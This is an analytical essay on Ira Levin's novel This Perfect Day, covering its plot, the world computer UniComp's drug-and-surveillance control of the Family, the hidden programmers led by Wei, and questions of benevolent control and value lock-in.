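# Ira Levin's "This Perfect Day" and rule by the world computer UniComp

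## The novel and its story

*This Perfect Day* is a science-fiction novel by the American writer Ira Levin, published by Random House in 1970. It is set a couple of centuries from now, when a single computer called UniComp runs the world. UniComp assigns every person's work, home and marriage and decides who may have children, and monthly drugs keep people content. There is no war or hunger. The hero, Chip, grows up under UniComp, escapes, and returns to blow up the computer.

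For readers concerned with AI, the book raises questions about benevolent control and value lock-in. Benevolent control is rule that the rulers justify as being for people's own good, whether or not those people agreed to it. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs the future and nobody can change it. In an early review, *Levin, "This Perfect Day"* (1975), the libertarian historian Ralph Raico described a world state under a self-appointed elite that defines itself as "benevolent." As for lock-in, the world has had one government for 141 years when the story opens, and its maps show nowhere else to go.

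### Levin and the publication of the book

Levin (1929–2007) was a New Yorker who wrote more plays than novels, though people mostly remember the novels. His first, *A Kiss Before Dying* (1953), was a murder mystery that he wrote in his early twenties, and it won the Edgar Award for best first novel. His second, *Rosemary's Baby* (1967), is about a young woman tricked into bearing Satan's child. It has sold five million copies, according to The Independent's obituary, *Ira Levin* (2007). In *The Stepford Wives* (1972), the husbands of a Connecticut town replace their wives with obedient robots. *This Perfect Day*, the third of his seven novels, came out between *Rosemary's Baby* and *The Stepford Wives*. It never matched the popularity of either and, unlike them, has not been made into a Hollywood film.

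In 2002 an interviewer asked Levin why his novels so often became cultural reference points. He said, in an answer reproduced on the *Books* page of his official website, that he was interested only in suspense situations that touch society at large. His examples included "the computer-controlled society of This Perfect Day" alongside his better-known books. He tested a new idea by asking whether, if it really happened, it would rate at least a paragraph in the *New York Times*.

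Mises Daily's *Ira Levin and This Perfect Day*, a podcast transcript from a libertarian institute, traces the novel's politics to Ayn Rand, a novelist who championed individualism. Levin seems to have read and liked her books, and he attended some lectures at the institute that Nathaniel Branden ran to teach her ideas. It is less clear how well he knew Rand personally. Branden insisted that Levin never belonged to her circle, but remembered him visiting once or twice on evenings when she was there.

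The hardcover of *This Perfect Day* was published in February 1970. Kirkus Reviews (1969) gives a release date of February 16, 1969, which cannot be right, because Levin's dedication, at the back of the book, says he finished it in June 1969. The bibliographic entry for the first printing, Author Wars' *This Perfect Day*, reports that line and a "2/70" on the jacket flap, so Kirkus is probably a year off. The book is also sometimes dated to June 1970, which may come from the book-club edition. Author Wars lists that edition with an April 1970 printing and a likely offering in May or June.

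The first edition had 309 pages and cost $6.95, according to a short review in Time. The book later went out of print. It returned to print in paperback in November 2010, and Blackstone Publishing issued a new edition in August 2024.

### The world of the Family

The society in the novel began with what its characters call the Unification, when the world's nations became one state. Glenn (2019), in *Best YA & YYA Lit 1970 (8)*, credits two leaders, Wei Li Chun and Bob Wood, with the state's existence. Levin says almost nothing about Wood except that he presented the Unification treaty. The authorities later merged the world's supercomputers into a single computer under the Swiss Alps, near Geneva. During Chip's childhood, some old people still remember the time before it.

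Humanity calls itself the Family, and each person is a "member", a "brother" or a "sister". Eugenics has merged the races so thoroughly that a body never rejects a transplant, and everyone speaks one language. Boys receive one of four names (Bob, Jesus, Karl or Li) and girls one of four (Anna, Mary, Peace or Yin). Because hundreds of millions of people share each name, everyone also has a number made up of nine letters and digits. The name and number together are called a "nameber". Chip's is Li RM35M4419. Members wear the number on a permanent bracelet, which they touch to scanners as they move about.

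The boys' names honour the four figures whom the Family reveres. Children bounce a ball to a rhyme about them, which TV Tropes' *This Perfect Day*, a fan-written guide to the plot, reproduces:

> Christ, Marx, Wood, and Wei
> Led us to this perfect day.

Each later verse reorders the four names and adds a line. One of these lines, "All but Wei were sacrificed", reveals the novel's main secret about 200 pages early if taken literally.

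Levin adds small comic details to this world. Wednesday has become Woodsday and March the month of Marx, according to Mal Warwick on Books, a review site, and members celebrate Marxmas as well as Christmas. They wear identical coveralls and eat "totalcakes", which gain a second flavour about halfway through Chip's life. "Fight" and "hate" are obscenities, while the common four-letter word for sex is polite. A member who acts selfishly or wants to choose for himself is considered "sick" and given more treatment, the compulsory monthly dose that keeps everyone calm. According to rumour, some members are "incurable" and live somewhere beyond the reach of Uni, as members call the computer. People die at about 62 and believe this is the natural lifespan.

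The Family also controls the weather, and rain falls only at night, on a schedule. Engineers have nearly eliminated earthquakes. There are settlements on Mars and Venus, with their own computers that do the work of UniComp.

Reviewers disagree on when the action begins. Raico, quoted in Mises Daily, puts it in year 141 of the Unification, while Mal Warwick on Books puts it in 145 and the ending in 172. The earlier date fits the other evidence better. Cannonball Read (2018), another review site, has Chip aged about 6 at the start and about 37 at the end, so an ending in 172 implies a start in about 141. The "35" in his nameber also looks very much like a birth year of 135, which would make him ten in 145, his age on a journey with his parents that Mal Warwick describes.

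### Growing up and coming alive

Levin divides *This Perfect Day* into four parts, titled Growing Up, Coming Alive, Getting Away and Fighting Back in Perlego's listing of the recent edition.

Chip is an ordinary child of the Family except that an error in the genetic programming has given him one green eye and one brown. His grandfather, Papa Jan, helped to build UniComp and remembers when people had all sorts of names. He calls the boy Chip, as in a chip off the old block. Papa Jan teaches him a private game of "wanting things", in which Chip imagines what job he would pick if it were up to him. He also tells him about a tunnel. Levin plants many such details early and uses them later. Chip's adviser, who watches over his mental health and reports to Uni, tells him that "deciding" and "picking" are forms of selfishness. Chip tries to put the game out of his mind.

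He mostly succeeds. As a young man he works as a genetic taxonomist, a job that helps to make the human race still more uniform, and he breaks only small rules, such as obtaining art materials for a member who had been refused them. Oddities like this attract the attention of a secret group of members who have learned to get by on weaker treatments and who choose their own names. King runs a medical centre and searches members' records there for possible recruits. Lilac, his girlfriend, is inquisitive and strong-willed, with skin darker than the Family's standard. Snowflake is an albino. Levin's official site opens its page *This Perfect Day (Book)* with a line from an anonymous note in the novel, "You are only partly alive", which sums up what the group believes about everyone on full treatment.

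To join them properly, Chip has to trick Uni into lowering his dose, and the idea horrifies him. Raico writes in Mises Wire that Chip argues with himself, recalling that Uni has fed, clothed and schooled him, and even permitted his conception. He thinks, "As if consent had anything to do with a treatment" for his own health and that of the whole Family.

He goes through with it. On lower doses, the group's members smoke tobacco, tell jokes, and have sex with much more feeling and more often than the once a week that full treatment allows. Chip begins an affair with Snowflake, although he wants Lilac. He also wants the group to attack Uni or at least find a way out of the Family, but the group's leader tells him both are impossible.

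Meanwhile, in a museum storeroom, Chip finds history books from before the Unification and is amazed by the number of "non-productive members" in the old world, among them soldiers, bankers and policemen. (The Swedish novel he tries to translate is Levin's own *A Kiss Before Dying*, a private joke.) He and Lilac discover that blue patches cover a number of islands on the museum's old maps, and that modern maps leave those islands out. They think incurables may live there. King calls this nonsense, but Chip learns that King has already had dealings with incurables. Before Chip can tell Lilac, his adviser finds out about his reduced treatments. The authorities round up the group and drug everyone back into docility except King, who kills himself first.

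### Getting away

Chip spends several years as a contented member again. Then a rare earthquake delays his monthly treatment. In the extra days he starts to wake up, and he remembers Lilac and the islands. When the next treatment comes, he shields his arm from the nozzle, and for the first time in his life he is entirely free of the drugs.

Chip tracks Lilac down and abducts her. She is still on full treatment, remembers nothing of their plans, and fights him. He rapes her. As the drugs wear off, she recalls the islands and chooses to go on with him. Some of the book's admirers leave this part out. The plot summary in Mises Daily, for example, has Chip reach the island with "one of the younger, more radical women" and mentions neither the abduction nor the rape. TV Tropes includes the rape and notes that Chip had risked his own escape for Lilac's sake.

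On a beach the two find an abandoned boat that seems to have been left there for them, and they set out for Majorca. A man comes out to meet them at sea, pretends to welcome them, then takes their boat at gunpoint and leaves them in the water.

Chip and Lilac find Majorca poor and mean. Its official name is Liberty, and a general rules it as dictator. The natives call escaped members "steelies", after their bracelets, and keep them in the worst jobs with no political rights. Among themselves, the escaped members call the natives "Lunkies". But there are no treatments on the island, and people choose their own work, marry whom they like and live as long as they can. Chip and Lilac marry and have a son.

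### Fighting back

Chip comes to suspect that the island is a prison and that Uni let the refugees escape to it. At a meeting of natives and fellow refugees, he calls for a fight against Uni, but nobody volunteers. One of the more radical people there advises him to be grateful for his wife, the child on the way and a small amount of freedom. People at the meeting tell him that others have gone to the mainland to attack Uni and that none have come back.

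Chip goes ahead anyway. UniComp needs constant cooling, so he plans to blow up its refrigeration system. Julia, a devout businesswoman and the general's sister, pays for the expedition, and Chip recruits and trains a small team of incurables. They cross to the mainland and head for the Alps, losing people on the way. According to Mises Daily, only Chip and one other reach UniComp. At the last moment Dover, a friend from the island, pulls a gun. He works for the other side, and he marches the raiders down into a luxurious underground city beside the computer.

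The people who live there are the programmers, the hidden elite who govern the Family. They wear silk, eat real food and do not die at 62. Their leader is Wei, the fourth name in the children's rhyme, whom the rest of the world believes long dead. He is very old and has stayed alive by having surgeons transplant his head onto one young body after another. He explains that the raid was a test and that those who get this far have earned a place among the programmers, which he offers to Chip.

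Chip accepts. He sounds out a few of his new colleagues but thinks better of it, and then confides in nobody while he works to win Wei's trust. He even lets surgeons replace his green eye with a brown one. Nine months later another party of raiders arrives from the islands and is welcomed in the same way. Chip slips away from the welcome with the raiders' explosives and heads for the computer. Wei, who has the body of a young athlete, tries to stop him, and they fight hard. Wei admits that he has simply enjoyed being in control, and shortly afterwards he dies of a gunshot wound.

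The explosives destroy UniComp. Chip climbs out of the underground city, past a furious programmer, and boards a helicopter for Majorca, where he hopes to find Lilac and their son. On the way he sees rain fall in the daytime for the first time.

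## How UniComp keeps people content and obedient

UniComp controls people through a loop. It collects information about each member of the Family, decides what that member may do and have, and changes his drugs if he begins to want something else. There is very little open force. Guns and prisons survive only as museum exhibits, according to Tzerisle's book blog review, *This Perfect Day by Ira Levin* (2012).

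### A bracelet at the scanner

Scanners stand in most doorways and wherever members collect goods. A member who wants a notebook touches his bracelet to the scanner, which identifies him to Uni. Uni then has a record of who is asking, where he is and what he wants, and it grants or refuses permission. If Uni grants it, he takes the notebook, apparently without paying. Chip first meets the ideas of "earning" and "owning" in old books, according to Zenwind's blog post *Book Review* (2015).

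According to TV Tropes, members also need Uni's permission to go through doors, and each touch adds to Uni's record of their movements.

According to Mal Warwick on Books, Chip's roommate Karl likes to draw but cannot get Uni's permission for notebooks, so Chip obtains them for him. This works because permission depends on who takes the notebook, and nothing at the scanner shows who will use it. Karl needs a willing friend to exploit this small gap in the system.

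Refusing permission would be a weak form of control if members went on wanting what they could not have, so Uni also uses its records to curb those wants. In a Goodreads review, Michael says the bracelet data and the advisers' notes together guide Uni's choice of rewards and punishments. Another Goodreads reviewer, Peter, says that signs of curiosity or independent choice are likely to bring a higher dose or stronger drugs at the next treatment. After that, the member probably stops wanting the notebook.

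### What Uni assigns

UniComp also decides the major matters of a member's life, including how many children he has. It schedules sex, which Tzerisle gives as ten minutes on Saturday nights. Members need permission to travel, even for the pilgrimage to UniComp that each should make at least once. As an adult, Chip sees his parents twice a year, and Uni moves him from one posting to another.

Uni holds the population at eight billion by controlling births and sending people to the space colonies. Some members, including Chip, are therefore not allowed to have children. He considers getting married, but without children "there didn't seem much point." *This Perfect Day by Ira Levin* (2019), a review on the blog Venusian Frog Broth, calls this a "staggering throwaway line", and it is chilling because Chip does not complain.

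Other members don't feel that they are missing anything. When Chip asks a girlfriend which job she would pick if she had to, she is confused at first, then calls the question silly and "sick". "We get classified; there's nothing to think about," she says. She has no hidden preference because she has never compared one job with another.

### The monthly treatment

For a treatment, a member puts an arm through a rubber-rimmed opening in a machine, where a disc presses against the skin and delivers the drugs. Levin describes the sensation as "tickled-buzzed-stung". The mixture includes vaccines, contraceptives and a drug that reduces aggression and the sex drive. Uni adds tranquillizers for members it decides need them. The treatments also stop men from growing beards and women from developing breasts, according to Mal Warwick on Books.

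Much of the treatment is ordinary medicine, which makes the rest harder to object to. The tranquillizers come in the same dose as the vaccines, so a member who turned down the tranquillizers would have to turn down the vaccines as well.

The drugs dull curiosity and imagination along with aggression. Chip has had only five or six dreams in his life before he escapes the full dose, and the dreams he has afterward are far more vivid. He also starts to question nearly everything around him, from totalcakes to his own work.

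A fully treated member has no wish to be free of the drugs. When doubts trouble him, he looks forward to his next treatment because it will take them away. The system is so stable because each treatment removes the desire to avoid the next one. The Family's geneticists are also trying to breed people who are docile from birth.

### Advisers and the duty to inform

Scanners can record where members go, but Uni relies on advisers to detect what troubles them. TV Tropes describes an adviser as a mixture of psychiatrist, father confessor and parole officer. Members meet theirs every week, and an adviser who notices something wrong can arrange an early treatment.

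Members also report on one another openly at these meetings. They consider it a kindness, because they believe a friend who behaves oddly is ill and needs help. Informers in most police states betray someone, or at least know that others would see it that way, but members of the Family think they would be letting a friend down by keeping quiet. Chip gives his adviser information about other people for years, then later feels guilty about it and begins to hold things back.

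### "Fight", "hate" and "sick"

The Family's language makes this kind of reporting easier. Members use the word "sick" both for a man who wants to pick his own job and for one who hits people, which implies that both need a doctor. "Fight" and "hate" are obscenities, and "Fight you, brother-hater!" is about the foulest thing a member can say. A member who did hate Uni would therefore have trouble saying so without offending others.

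Children learn early that "losing's the same as winning". Members sing of a Family "free of all selfishness, aggressiveness and greed", and they know the past only as the "pre-Uni chaos" and never really study it. Even the pictures on the walls come from a small approved set, including *Wei Addressing the Chemotherapists*.

A member who is thanked replies, "No, thank Uni," as the science-fiction writer Jo Walton recalls in her review for Reactor. Religion in the old sense is gone, but members regard Uni as all-knowing and good. When Chip submits a piece of research to Uni, his preface sounds like the opening of a confession.

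### Death at 62

Uni kills members at about age 62 by giving them a fatal dose through the usual treatment machine. Members believe these deaths are natural. Some die at 61 or 63, which makes the pattern harder to notice. The Family also teaches that people died much younger before the Unification, so a life of 62 years seems like an achievement. Chip and Lilac are stunned when they read an old novel in which an elderly character has a transplant to prolong his life.

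Uni kills members at about the same age for an economic reason. According to Mises Daily, it has calculated that members, on average, begin to cost the Family more than they contribute shortly after their 62nd birthday. The rule is crude even in economic terms, because the average includes people who still contribute more than they cost at 70 and people who stopped doing so at 50. The calculation also leaves out what members themselves would gain from living longer.

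The secrecy is revealing too. The drugs make people accept almost anything, but the regime does not trust them to accept this.

### Where the control fails

Uni keeps people docile with treatments, and it sets the doses partly by how people behave. Because it cannot read minds, people can fool it by acting. The secret group that recruits Chip has worked out which behaviour earns a weaker treatment, and its members teach him to fake it. As his dose falls he becomes more alert, which presumably makes him better at faking and so helps him keep the dose low.

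Advisers are the main defence against this, and it is Chip's adviser who catches him.

Another weakness is that the drugs wear off. Chip becomes more creative and questioning in the last few days before each monthly treatment, as Peter notes on Goodreads. After the new dose, he dismisses those days as a passing sickness. Normally the dose arrives before he can act on his doubts. The system depends on every treatment being on time, so the delay after the earthquake is enough to wake him.

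Chip gets the idea of shielding his arm at a picnic, when somebody spills a drink and he sees a leaf lying flat on the wet stone. The stone under the leaf is dry, and a thin covering on his arm keeps the drugs out in the same way. UniComp apparently cannot check whether a dose has got through the skin.

None of these methods requires special equipment or much technical knowledge. But a member has to want to escape treatment to use them, and the treatments make that desire rare.

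### Refusal as a symptom

The group teaches Chip the idea of "consent", which it explains as "your body is yours, not Uni's". His first reaction, that consent has nothing to do with medicine, comes straight from his schooling. The reasoning behind it goes roughly as follows:

1. The treatments keep each member healthy, and the health of the whole Family depends on the health of each member.
2. Conflicts between a member and the Family are always medical. They are never ethical or political.
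3. A member who refuses treatment is therefore showing a symptom of illness.
4. The right response to a symptom is treatment.

Refusing a dose is therefore a reason to get a bigger one. This conclusion depends mostly on the second premise, which Mises Wire reports as part of the Family's philosophy. That premise is also why the novel can be read as a picture of a "therapeutic state", as in *The rise of the Therapeutic State* (Grossberg, 2020).

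Some illnesses do cloud a patient's judgement, and doctors sometimes treat such patients against their will. But a doctor who does this should have some evidence of illness besides the refusal itself. The Family requires no such evidence because it regards wanting to decide for oneself as an illness, so even a member's excellent reasons for refusing would count only as symptoms.

The first premise is also false, because the machine that is supposed to protect Chip's health will eventually kill him, though he does not know this yet.

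Almost nobody refuses the monthly treatments, but this does not show that members of the Family approve of them, because the drugs weaken the capacities a person would need in order to object. Billions of people hold out their arms every month, many of them gladly, and they would do so whether or not they would approve with a clear head. Their contentment is real, but it is evidence only of how they feel.

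A defender of the regime might answer that a clear head is not neutral either, because an untreated person's own aggression and selfishness influence how he judges the drugs, and that his judgement should therefore not count for more. The best reply is that only someone who has lived both ways can compare them. Chip and his friends have lived both ways and prefer a clear head, but they are an unusual sample, because their group looks for people who already seem a little odd. To find out what most members would choose, the regime would have to take them off the drugs for a while, tell them the truth and ask, which it never does.

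By the time Lilac's drugs wear off and she decides to go on with Chip, he has abducted and raped her, and she is a fugitive who depends on him, so her decision is not a fair test of this kind. Her agreement has the same defect as the members' contentment, because it comes after somebody else has taken control of her body and circumstances. Chip has learned that a person's body is her own, but he ignores that principle as completely as Uni does. Walton objects that Levin presents Chip's obsession with Lilac as part of what leads him towards freedom.

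### Contentment against joy and pain

The Family still has a strong case. It has ended war, hunger, violent crime and most diseases. Glenn points out that everyone has a job, a home and enough to eat. Men and women do the same work and share child care, and there is no sexual double standard.

The members are also happy, or at least content. Walton contrasts them with the characters in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who live with fear and backbiting. She describes the people of the Family as "genetically and chemically really content" and finds their lives bland but not miserable. This removes the usual objection to tyranny, that its subjects suffer. Most of the suffering in the book is on the islands, where people are free of Uni.

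Uni's economic planning is unusually simple because the Family's members have learned to want nothing but totalcakes and coveralls. Uni therefore needs far less information than planners who must satisfy billions of different tastes. This helps answer a fair reason to doubt that the Family could feed itself. Jeff Riggenbach argues in Mises Daily that a planned economy needs market prices to copy from somewhere, and the Family has no large free economy beside it.

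Using drugs to change how people feel is not wrong in itself. Walton observes that real drugs have allowed some depressed people to function for the first time in their lives. Unlike people under UniComp, a patient who takes an antidepressant by choice can notice what it does, complain about it and stop.

Walton says that Levin explicitly contrasts contentment with the possibility of joy and pain, and strongly favors joy and pain. That choice is based on the assumption that joy and pain are inseparable. They are in the novel, because the treatments that reduce aggression also reduce joy. It would be much harder to argue against a drug that removed misery and left joy intact.

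Levin also has to assume that a good life takes more than feeling content, since otherwise the Family's society would clearly be better. He also has to assume that the joys of a free world are worth its pains, even though they often go to different people. Chip finds love and adventure in his freedom, but someone else might end up in a war and say he would have been better off living quietly in the Family and eating totalcakes.

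Finally, the choice leaves out anything in between. One Goodreads reviewer complains that dystopian novels keep offering the same two societies, one totalitarian and the other nominally free but ruled by brute force. Levin could have imagined a Family that told people what was in its treatments and gave them only to those who wanted them. Perhaps enough members would have accepted the treatments to keep the peace, but nobody in the novel tries this.

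## How the regime survives dissent, and who commands the computer

The treatments keep nearly everyone in the Family docile, but a few members resist the drugs or fake symptoms to get a lower dose. The programmers let the most persistent of them escape to islands that are poor and full of conflict, rather than hunting them down as most dictatorships would. They recruit those who come back with explosives to destroy UniComp.

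### Islands that members can find

Modern maps in the novel omit Majorca, Cuba, Madagascar, the Andamans and many other islands, according to Mal Warwick on Books. The regime patched the museum's old maps to hide the islands, though if it were set on secrecy it would have burned the maps. Chip and Lilac learn on Majorca that Uni leaves such clues on purpose, as a last resort for members whom the treatments fail to control.

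The boat on the beach is part of the same arrangement. *Big Brother, UniComp and the Circle*, a master's thesis (Eijmael, 2022), reports that Chip calls the boat "too convenient" and suspects a trap. Earlier, he worries that haze might keep the two of them ashore and wonders whether Uni made the haze to stop them. He is right that somebody has arranged things but wrong about the purpose, because Uni gains more if they leave than if they are caught.

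A character in the novel asks how somebody programming a perfectly stable society would "allow for biological freaks, 'incurables', possible trouble-makers", in a line quoted by readers on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site. The programmers' answer is the islands. Someone who escapes to Majorca can no longer unsettle his neighbours on the mainland, and the sea confines him without the need for guards. If his new life is hard, he is likely to blame the natives before he blames Uni.

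Life for those who escape is usually hard. *This Perfect Day* (2012), a review on the blog Elsewhen Library, describes Chip's lodgings as a shared tenement full of shrieking alcoholics and screaming children. He works in an iron mine and Lilac works in a factory, because they cannot live on one wage. Karl, the old roommate who wanted notebooks, has also reached the island and now calls himself Ashi. He has made a career as an artist, but only by flattering the natives and producing the commercial work they like. Among the other islands, the Falklands have no effective government, according to TV Tropes, and the strong do as they please.

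All this helps the programmers, because people who need two wages to pay the rent have little time or money for an expedition, and a few success stories like Ashi's encourage the rest to keep working. The programmers do not seem to need to run Majorca themselves, since its general and natives keep the refugees down for their own reasons.

The Elsewhen Library reviewer complains that Levin treats freedom on these terms as obviously better than life under Uni, when a reasonable person might hesitate. That is a fair criticism of Chip, who hardly seems to hesitate. The refugees who refuse to join his raid have at least thought about what they could lose, although they are comparing the island with death or capture rather than with going back to life under Uni.

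### The raid as a test

When Chip first proposes to fight Uni, Ashi tells him that others have tried it "a dozen times". The programmers expect these raids and send agents to the islands to join the raiders. TV Tropes calls the agents "shepherds". Dover, the agent who joins Chip, works for Immigrants' Assistance, which picks Chip and Lilac out of the sea, so he can look over new arrivals from the start.

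Dover also describes the islands as devious prisons, which TV Tropes lists among Levin's early hints. This is strange for an agent to say. Perhaps he wants to separate the refugees who don't mind the idea, and will stay where they are, from those who can't bear it and may start looking for explosives.

Before he leaves, Chip considers whether Uni might have spies on the island. He decides that it cannot, because such people "would need treatments to stay that way". He is wrong, since Dover is loyal to the programmers without treatments. But his mistake is reasonable, because everyone he has known who was loyal to Uni was also on its drugs, so he assumes that only the drugs make people loyal.

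Jeff Riggenbach explains in Mises Daily that Uni helps malcontents only if they get past certain obstacles on their own. Anyone who reaches the computer has therefore shown determination and resourcefulness, and the regime badly needs both. A fully treated member finds it silly to compare two jobs and could hardly choose between two policies for eight billion people. The Family has to recruit its rulers from people who have escaped its treatments, and most of the programmers are migrants from the Family.

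Each raid that gets through therefore helps the regime, because the programmers gain an able colleague and the islanders lose somebody who might have led them. The recruit never comes home, so the next would-be raider hears only that everyone who tried has vanished. A public execution would also discourage people, but the regime would lose the recruit's talent.

### Who decides

Accounts of the novel disagree about who is in charge. According to the page *This Perfect Day (Book)* on Levin's official website, a single supercomputer dictates everything. Mal Warwick on Books states that UniComp makes no decisions on its own, contrary to what everyone outside believes. Riggenbach says the programmers make the rules. Another account calls the word "programmer" misleading, because only Wei may program Uni and the others do administrative work.

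Part of this conflict is about the word "decide". No committee could rule on every member's request for a notebook, so Uni must grant or refuse such requests by itself. The claim that it makes no decisions "of its own" can only mean that somebody else sets the rules it applies.

The novel's text is fairly clear about who commands the computer. In a passage that Eijmael quotes, Wei tells Chip that "the ultimate decisions have to be made by untreated members". The rule about death at 62 supports Wei's claim, because the programmers live past that age, which means that somebody can exempt people from Uni's calculation. When Chip first works out the rule, he says that Uni has scanned its data and "decided" on 62, but he does not yet know that the programmers exist.

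The other programmers' power is less clear. Wei speaks of "untreated members" in the plural, which suggests that they share control, but he is trying to win over a recruit and has reason to exaggerate their role. Shortly before his death, when he no longer has that reason, he says "there's joy in having it, in controlling, in being the only one". The last phrase fits the account in which he keeps the programming to himself. Most likely, Uni runs daily life, the programmers administer, and Wei has the final say.

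UniComp never rebels or malfunctions. TV Tropes notes that it does exactly what its designers built it to do. Thomcat (2026), in a reader review on the site Worlds Without End, felt that the computer was leaning towards AI but that Levin chose to give ultimate power to the programmers.

The Family's mistake about who commands the computer protects Wei. Pilgrims to the mountain see what Ralph Raico, in Mises Wire, calls "pastel proxies". The real machine is further down, and Papa Jan once smuggled Chip in to see it. Members thank Uni for their food. Rebels hate it for their bracelets, and Julia, who pays for the raid, calls it "a monster straight out of hell". Hardly anyone thinks of plotting against Wei, because people believe he is dead.

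Papa Jan also told the young Chip that the computer belonged to the whole Family and so was partly his. Chip remembers this and tells Julia that Uni would not be so bad if the Family ran it, and that he would like to find out whether they could change its programming instead of destroying it. If Wei alone may program it, Chip would have had to take the job from him first.

### Wei's defence

In his 1975 review, Raico compared Wei to Chou En-lai, then the premier of China, and called him "a civilized and witty swine". Wei makes his case over a steak dinner, and his argument is better than one might expect.

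Wei first argues that the treatments leave people unfit to make the largest decisions, so some people have to go without them, and such people cannot live on cakes and television. Chip asks why the Family can't make its own decisions. Wei replies that it is incapable of making them reasonably. Untreated people, he says, are "mean and foolish and aggressive", and are driven mostly by selfishness and fear. He reminds Chip that he has already seen a sample of them on the island.

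Majorca is a poor sample because the programmers steer people they want to be rid of there, and it has little contact with the rest of the world and a steady supply of desperate newcomers. Its meanness is some evidence of how people behave without treatment, but it also reflects those conditions a good deal. Wei cannot blame the programmers for all of it, however, because the natives never lived under Uni and still chose to treat the refugees as an underclass.

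A worse problem with Wei's argument is that it applies to him. If selfishness and fear govern untreated people, and untreated people must make the ultimate decisions, then selfishness and fear govern those decisions. Wei could escape this conclusion only by showing that the programmers are exceptions. But they have passed a test of daring and cunning, which a cruel person could pass as easily as a kind one.

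The programmers also live in more luxury than the argument can justify. A programmer may need to be free of tranquillizers to think, but he doesn't need silk clothes or, as Mal Warwick on Books reports, young servants at all hours. Riggenbach paraphrases the official excuse, that good living is little to give the programmers in return for what they do for the Family. The Family has never had a chance to agree to this, since it doesn't know that it supports their luxury.

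Karl, one of the people Chip sounds out afterwards, offers a simpler defence, that any system the Family set up for itself would be a lot less efficient. That may well be true, but it would matter only to somebody who already thought efficiency more important than having a say, which is what Chip disputes.

### "There's joy in having it"

Wei's last words contradict much of this. Chip repeats them to an angry programmer on his way out of the mountain and adds that everything else was "rationalization" and "self-deception".

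Chip may be overstating his case a little. A man can enjoy power and also believe he is using it well, and the end of war and hunger is just as real whatever the motive of the person who brought it about.

Wei's motives matter a great deal to the claim that his rule is benevolent. Members of the Family cannot vote him out, argue with him or even learn that he is alive. Their only protection is his good will, so his motives matter more than an elected politician's would. Once he admits that he enjoys control for its own sake, they have no reason to expect him to give any of it up, even if they would be better off without him.

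Wei's transplants are further evidence, because a young body has to come from a young person. Uni kills ordinary members at 62 to save their upkeep. Several people have presumably lost most of their lives to keep Wei alive, and he does not seem to have counted that loss.

### How far the lock-in has gone

Value lock-in needs more than a strong government, because governments fall to foreign enemies, to the death of their leaders, or to subjects who remember something better. The Family has done much to remove each of these threats.

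The regime has no foreign enemies because no other state is left to conquer the Family or tempt its members with a different way of life. The only societies on Earth outside the Family are on the islands, and their poverty makes the Family look good.

The regime has not lost its leader to death either. Tyrannies often loosen when a dictator dies and his successors quarrel or change their minds, but Wei is still alive, even though his funeral has been held. The eugenics programme helps keep him alive, perhaps more than its workers know. Because of it, no body now rejects a transplant, so he has an unlimited supply of them.

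Members remember very little of any other life. When Chip remarks that the old world gave up efficiency for freedom and "we've done the reverse", Lilac corrects him: "It was done for us." The people now living under Uni never made the exchange, and the history they learn at school hides that there was one to make.

In the last and most ambitious part of the plan, according to Raico, scientists are working to remove the biological basis of aggressiveness and egotism and replace it with docility and loving kindness. The monthly treatments serve in the meantime. Wei confirms the plan to Chip and looks forward to "a Family improved genetically so that treatments no longer are needed", which will then spread to the stars.

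Inborn docility would change the nature of the regime because, unlike a drug, it would never wear off. The programmers would be the only people left who could compare the two conditions and object.

However, the work is unfinished when Chip attacks, and a few generations later there might have been nobody like him. Members still need their monthly dose, the islands are still outside the system, old books are still in a museum storeroom, and Chip himself was born with a green eye that the geneticists did not intend.

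### Why the lock-in fails

The programmers have put everything into one machine. Jo Walton points out in her review for Reactor that Uni has no backups and that losing the cooling plant would wipe its memory. An attacker therefore only has to disable the cooling plant, and doesn't need to defeat the Family or persuade any of its members.

They then bring the people most likely to do this inside the mountain. Every recruit from the Family has already escaped its treatments, usually by acting a part in front of an adviser, so the test selects for skill at deceiving the regime. The programmers give the recruits a good dinner and an argument, and after that can judge them by little except their behavior. They can't drug the recruits, because they need their minds clear. Chip, who fooled Uni as a young man by pretending to be a dull and healthy member, later fools Wei by acting like a contented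 programmer.

The agents are also careless in letting each party bring working explosives almost to the computer, perhaps because they would learn less about the raiders from a raid with dummy bombs. Chip finally succeeds by using bombs that other people brought there.

The scheme had worked well for the programmers. If Ashi's "dozen" is about right, it had stopped a dozen earlier attacks and given them new colleagues each time. But there was no second machine, so a single failure was enough to end UniComp's rule.

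Even then, the failure may be limited to Earth. The settlements on Mars and Venus have their own computers, which presumably keep running after an explosion under the Alps.

### Can such a system work?

Walton calls Uni "laughable", a giant supercooled mainframe that controls every aspect of the world every second without even a hard drive. She is right about the missing backup, and the book's age doesn't excuse it, because computer operators in 1970 already copied their data to tape. The best defence is that Wei has a political reason not to build a second UniComp. It would need its own staff and its own programmer, and he takes joy in "being the only one". But this would explain only why there is no second computer, since Wei could have kept a copy of the data without building one.

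Her other objection is to Wei's statement that the programmers are going to do away with the recruitment of rebels. She thinks the recruitment is a very clever idea and sees nothing else wrong with it, but she argues that if the system is necessary, it ought to stay necessary.

Wei's remarks at dinner suggest that the programmers need recruits only until the lock-in is complete. He wants "a corps of ever-living programmers so that the islands too can be unified". They recruit now because treated people cannot do the job and, presumably, because even programmers eventually die. If transplants let them live for ever, they will have few vacancies to fill. And if geneticists make everyone docile from birth, the islands will no longer be needed to contain rebels either.

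The plan has a drawback that Wei does not mention and might not see as one. A corps that never takes in anyone new will never hear from anyone who disagrees with it, and if it makes a serious mistake, nobody outside will be able to notice.

Riggenbach's doubt is economic and draws on the economist Ludwig von Mises's argument that a planner needs market prices to tell whether, for example, a ton of steel will do more good in a bridge or a railway. Riggenbach asks how the Family, with no freer country's prices to copy, could produce even modest prosperity, let alone last more than a hundred years.

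The members' simple tastes are only part of the answer, because the Family also controls the weather and settles other planets, and somebody has to decide how much steel and labour each project gets. Uni has one advantage over earlier planners. Members touch a scanner whenever they collect goods, so it has nearly complete records of what they use. Readers who accept that Uni schedules the rain will probably also accept that it could work out relative costs itself from these records.

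Even if Uni ran the economy badly, the Family could survive, because an economy can waste a great deal and still feed people who never complain. But the regime's proudest claim, its efficiency, would suffer, since without prices or complaints Uni would have difficulty measuring its waste.

Riggenbach also thinks that even a place as badly run as Majorca should be richer than the Family. This is awkward for Levin, because he relies largely on the island's poverty to contain the refugees. But Majorca is small, its rulers shut many of its workers out of the better jobs, and the Family, which is nearly the whole world, does not trade with it. The island has an iron mine but hardly anyone abroad to buy the iron, so it could well be poorer than even a wasteful Family.

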